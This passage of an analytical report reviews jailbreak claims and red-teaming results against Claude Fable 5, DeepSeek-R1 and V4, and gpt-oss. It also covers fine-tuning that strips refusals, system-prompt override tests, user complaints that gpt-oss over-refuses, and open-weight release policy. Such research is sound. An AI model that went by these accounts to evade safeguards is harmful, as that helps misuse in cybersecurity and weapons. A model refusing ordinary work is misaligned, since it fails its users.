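Anthropic kept working on its classifiers. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that more than 1,700 hours of red teaming produced no attack that got the model to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. On June 9, 2026, the company released Claude Fable 5, with safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity as well as biology and chemistry. An outside bounty program had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, according to a company statement in ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model*.

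Pliny claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 shortly after its release, with screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. This time an Anthropic spokesperson responded in detail, telling the trade publication SecurityWeek that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information already available to the public (*Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*). The first point is plausible because Fable 5 automatically routes sensitive questions to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and a user could mistake one model's answer for the other's. But only Anthropic had the records needed to check, and SecurityWeek describes no outside review.

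The spokesperson also said that Pliny had not demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems, only a way to coax the model into continuing after it had refused. That claim depends on a narrow meaning of "jailbreak". In the ordinary sense, getting past the model's own refusals is enough, even if there was nothing for the classifiers to block. Anthropic itself used the word more broadly later that month. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguished minor jailbreaks, which unlock material that is very unlikely to be harmful, from universal ones, and classed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by then as minor.

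A different finding, by researchers at Amazon, had far greater consequences. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of their report, the US government ordered Anthropic on June 12 to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a less restricted version for selected partners. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

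Anthropic complied with the directive but objected to it in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), arguing that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It later reported that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. Katie Moussouris, an outside security specialist, offered some support, telling The Atlantic that the behavior was "the model working as intended" for defensive work (quoted in Willison, 2026).

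The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and users regained access to Fable 5 the next day, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by Anthropic's count, blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. However, the classifier also raises more false alarms during routine programming.

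Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of an agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Under the draft, a jailbreak's severity depends on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many harmful tasks it works for, how much effort an attack would take, and how easily other people could find the method. Pliny's screenshots from 2025 would be hard to score on most of these points.

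In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), FAR.AI tried to measure directly how broadly jailbreaks work and how much they cost to develop. It ran the same automated attacks on four leading models and counted a method as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. It found no such method for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost an attacker more than $14,000. Developing an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every field tested cost $58, which makes Pliny's release-day claim about that model easy to believe. FAR.AI cautions that a skilled attacker could do better than its tools, and that a model that withstood them is not necessarily secure.

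## What did the jailbreaks add to the debate over open-weight models?

Pliny's jailbreaks of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss added little to the debate over open-weight models, because researchers already had cheap ways to remove an open-weight model's refusals more thoroughly. More useful evidence came from measurements of how well these models resisted attack and from OpenAI's tests of what gpt-oss could do once it no longer refused.

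### Why public weights change the question

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026, but DeepSeek can't switch off downloaded copies of R1. OpenAI acknowledged in its launch report, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), that it could neither revoke access to gpt-oss nor add protections after release.

Further training, known as fine-tuning, also removes refusals cheaply and without a clever prompt. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that whoever does this can share the altered model, so later users need neither the money nor the skill. Fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens refusals by accident.

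Jailbreaks still matter to companies that host open models and to people who lack the hardware or expertise to retrain them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may use an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, where monitoring makes the search harder. But a determined attacker with the weights can remove the refusals altogether, so the danger of releasing a model depends on how much it can help when it doesn't refuse.

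### Censorship and refusals in DeepSeek-R1

Much of the early excitement about jailbreaking R1 concerned Chinese politics rather than weapons or crime. DeepSeek's own chatbot sometimes started to answer a sensitive question and then deleted the text. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, took this as a sign that a separate layer was censoring the model, and guessed that downloaded copies would be freer because Chinese rules are stricter for public-facing products. Of two people who had tried downloaded copies, Kevin Xu found them uncensored, while David Finsterwalder got frequent refusals.

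They may have been testing different models. Finsterwalder named the 7B, 8B and 70B versions, which are smaller Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. The host also mattered, as Xu found that DeepSeek's model on an independent cloud service answered differently from both the official chatbot and a local copy. Mowshowitz, who quotes the exchange, concluded that the weights contain some political bias but that the heavier censorship comes from the layer on top, which seems the most plausible reading.

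A US House committee reported in March 2025 that DeepSeek altered or suppressed answers on 85 percent of politically sensitive topics, according to Tech Jack Solutions. That figure does not measure R1's refusals on other subjects, and a chatbot that avoids discussing Tiananmen Square can still help with a cyberattack.

Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published the best-known test of those other refusals on January 31, 2025. They gave R1 50 prompts from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, on subjects including cybercrime, misinformation and dangerous chemicals. R1 blocked none of them, an attack success rate of 100 percent. *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025) gives only one comparison figure, 26 percent for OpenAI's o1-preview, though the researchers said that other leading models had also shown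 at least partial resistance.

Fifty prompts is a small sample, but R1 failed to block any of them. If it had blocked even 6 percent of such prompts, and each prompt were an independent trial, the chance of it failing all 50 would have been less than 5 percent. As evidence that R1 resisted known attacks poorly, the test is much better than a screenshot. The result also makes Pliny's success with R1 unremarkable.

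Although R1's refusals were weak, it did refuse some harmful requests. *Illusory Safety*, a 2025 FAR.AI report by Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, found that a 70B model distilled from R1 refused almost every undisguised harmful request. It also found that fine-tuning could remove nearly all refusals, both from this model and from closed models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let customers fine-tune.

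*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) uses similar evidence to argue that restricting open weights is misdirected, because the weakness lies in fine-tuning, which most commercial providers also offer. A closed model's refusals can indeed be just as fragile, but Murphy and colleagues noted that a simple filter on the models' replies would have stopped their attacks on the closed models. The companies could add such a filter or stop offering fine-tuning at any time, while DeepSeek can do neither for a copy on someone else's computer.

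### What OpenAI tested before releasing gpt-oss

OpenAI tested gpt-oss against jailbreaks that were already publicly known and compared the results with o4-mini, one of its closed models. The model card gives the share of outputs that were not unsafe. Subtracting those scores from 100 percent gives these attack success rates:

| Forbidden content | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
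| Nonviolent crime | 2.1% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Violence | 1.7% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 0.7% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Sexual content | 1.1% | 3.0% | 2.6% |

The larger model did about as well as o4-mini overall, and the smaller one did slightly worse. None of the rates is zero, and they are weak evidence of how either model would handle a new method, or an old one that someone like Pliny has adjusted for it.

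Both gpt-oss models were noticeably worse than o4-mini at following the system prompt when a user tried to override it. In one test, the system prompt forbade the model to say "access granted" unless a secret condition was met, and the user tried to make it say so anyway. o4-mini resisted 92 percent of the time, gpt-oss-120b 78 percent and gpt-oss-20b 64 percent. OpenAI warned that businesses running gpt-oss may therefore be less able to prevent jailbreaks through the system prompt than OpenAI is with o4-mini. But these businesses can fine-tune the model to resist attacks they encounter.

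All these results describe the models as OpenAI released them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) consider this a flaw in the usual way of assessing open releases, because an attacker can alter the model. They therefore altered gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might, first training away its refusals. This brought its refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to zero while preserving its general abilities. OpenAI therefore had an unreleased version that refused almost nothing before Pliny announced a jailbreak.

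The researchers then trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, specialized data and perhaps millions of dollars' worth of computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI wanted to know whether such an attacker could bring the model to the "High" threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the company's system for tracking severe risks. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

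The biology version beat OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already judged to be below High, by one point on one of OpenAI's four main tests and scored lower on the rest. The biology version knew a lot about biology but remained worse than human experts at working out why a laboratory procedure had failed. The cybersecurity version came within three percentage points of o3 on professional-level hacking challenges. No model in the comparison completed any of five simulated attacks on computer networks, even with hints. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b stayed below High in both fields.

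OpenAI also asked the evaluation group METR, the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they marked as most urgent. The review was a meaningful check on the method, but OpenAI still drew the final conclusion itself.

A more lasting problem is that the scores are probably lower bounds, as OpenAI says, because better tools or techniques could bring out more of the model's capabilities. A company can respond to such an advance by tightening access to a closed model, but attackers can apply techniques discovered years later to the same gpt-oss weights.

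OpenAI had assessed how much gpt-oss could help someone make a chemical weapon, and it reached its conclusion with the model's refusals already removed. Pliny's list of outputs included instructions for the nerve agent VX, but screenshots of them can't refute that conclusion. They show that the model would write about chemical weapons, which OpenAI had not ruled out.

### Was gpt-oss hard to jailbreak?

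Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, a security team at the University of Chicago's XLab, spent about 15 hours attacking gpt-oss-20b and called it "exceptionally robust to black-box jailbreaks", meaning attacks that work only through the model's inputs and outputs. The team also broke the model, even though its assessment seems to conflict with Pliny's announcement. An attack designed for the model's weaknesses succeeded on about 85 percent of requests when the team could retry with different wordings. After more adjustments by hand, the team eventually got an answer to every request it tried. It counted any nontrivial harmful information as a success, and says a stricter standard would have produced a much lower rate.

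A skilled person who keeps trying can jailbreak even an unusually resistant model. Pliny's remark about having to tweak the jailbreak is consistent with this, though Pliny may have been working on the larger model.

OpenAI's $500,000 red teaming challenge doesn't help settle how robust the models were. The model card came out before anyone could have won, and the XLab post doesn't report an outcome. Even with results, a contest that pays for new flaws would show only that they exist, without measuring how often attacks fail.

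The XLab team also noticed that gpt-oss-20b sometimes agreed to write explicit sexual scenes and then produced gibberish. The team suspected that OpenAI had filtered such material out of the training data. If so, this protection differs from refusal training, because removing a refusal doesn't give the model knowledge it never acquired.

OpenAI roughly halved several biology-related datasets when training gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found that this had no substantial effect on the model's biology scores compared with o4-mini's.

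Many users had the opposite complaint, that gpt-oss refused too much. According to Roe and colleagues, some people in the open source community thought the models were too cautious to be useful, or that safety training had damaged their performance. Scores for resisting jailbreaks don't measure excessive refusal, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Excessive caution is also a poor defense for an open model, because an attacker can retrain the model. The caution still inconveniences people who use the model as released, and it gives people with harmless purposes a reason to look for an altered copy.

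### The case for and against release

Writing about R1 in January 2025, Mowshowitz argued that "None of our known alignment techniques survive contact with open weights." He thought the only known defense was that R1 and earlier models weren't capable enough to cause the worst harms, and he didn't expect that to last. He added that releasing an ordinary model in effect also releases a version trained to reason at length, because others can add that ability cheaply. He estimated that the computing to turn DeepSeek's V3 into R1 cost perhaps $2 million to $3 million.

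OpenAI's experiment supports Mowshowitz's factual claim, because the model stopped refusing and kept its abilities. The company released gpt-oss because it judged those abilities insufficient for severe harm and because other open models already came close. It compared gpt-oss with a later version of R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On most biology tests, at least one of them scored at or near gpt-oss's level, but gpt-oss did significantly better than all three on a new test of laboratory troubleshooting. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other three for biology, so the real gap may have been smaller.

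The comparison with existing models is reasonable for a single release, because withholding gpt-oss would not have removed the others. It is less reassuring as a general rule, because each developer can use the previous release to justify a slightly riskier one, and public models may eventually become dangerous through a series of small steps. An absolute limit such as OpenAI's High threshold could prevent this if developers set it low enough and test honestly.

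People who favor open release have reasons beyond the weakness of current models. Tse and colleagues list independent scrutiny, safety research that requires access to the weights, and private use where sensitive data must stay on local machines. Defenders can also run and adapt the models to find vulnerabilities in their own systems. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that an AI can really belong to its user only if its weights are open, since otherwise a company lends it out under its own rules. The post also acknowledges that openness makes it impossible to keep criminals from using the AI.

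Governments have not yet settled on an answer. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, but recommended building the capacity to monitor the risks and act on them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered approach instead of a simple choice between open and closed. Tse and colleagues, who work at the safety organization Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, want developers who plan to publish a model's weights to react to warning signs at lower levels of capability, since they will have fewer ways to limit the damage after release.

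No policy body or legislator is known to have cited Pliny's jailbreaks of R1 or gpt-oss in this debate. Among researchers, the closest thing to a citation is Yudkowsky's January 2025 post about Pliny, which apurvns reads as a criticism of the companies in general. The policy arguments use fine-tuning experiments instead, which show more directly what an attacker can do with public weights.

### Open-weight safeguards in 2026

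DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model on April 24, 2026 (Muller, 2026, *China's DeepSeek launches preview of new AI model*). Less than three weeks later, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) reported in *Security Stress Test* that even attackers with little skill could get past the safeguards of V4 Pro, the larger version, 98 to 100 percent of the time. The tests covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. One public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor worked unchanged, though it is unclear whether Pliny wrote it. Cisco's test of R1 differed too much for an exact comparison, but these results give no sign that DeepSeek's refusals had become much harder to bypass since then.

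DeepSeek commissioned an outside evaluation of a later version, V4 Pro 0813, and had no power to revise or veto the findings, according to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) reported that the evaluation found progress over the previous version, but that the protections were still fragile and left a risk of misuse, particularly in cybersecurity. The findings matter most to businesses that host the model themselves, because they have to supply any further safeguards.

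Better refusals would not solve the problem of fine-tuning. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. The hypothetical attacker OpenAI considered, with a budget in the millions, could afford far more.

*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports on attempts to remove a dangerous ability that a developer discovers in a finished model. To be useful, the removal would have to work at that late stage, survive an attacker's efforts to reverse it, and leave harmless skills intact. The researchers used harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, such as factual recall and running code, and none of the methods they tried met all three requirements. They don't expect any method to make recovery impossible,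 since an attacker with enough computing power could train a new model from scratch. They aim instead to make recovery as expensive as they can.
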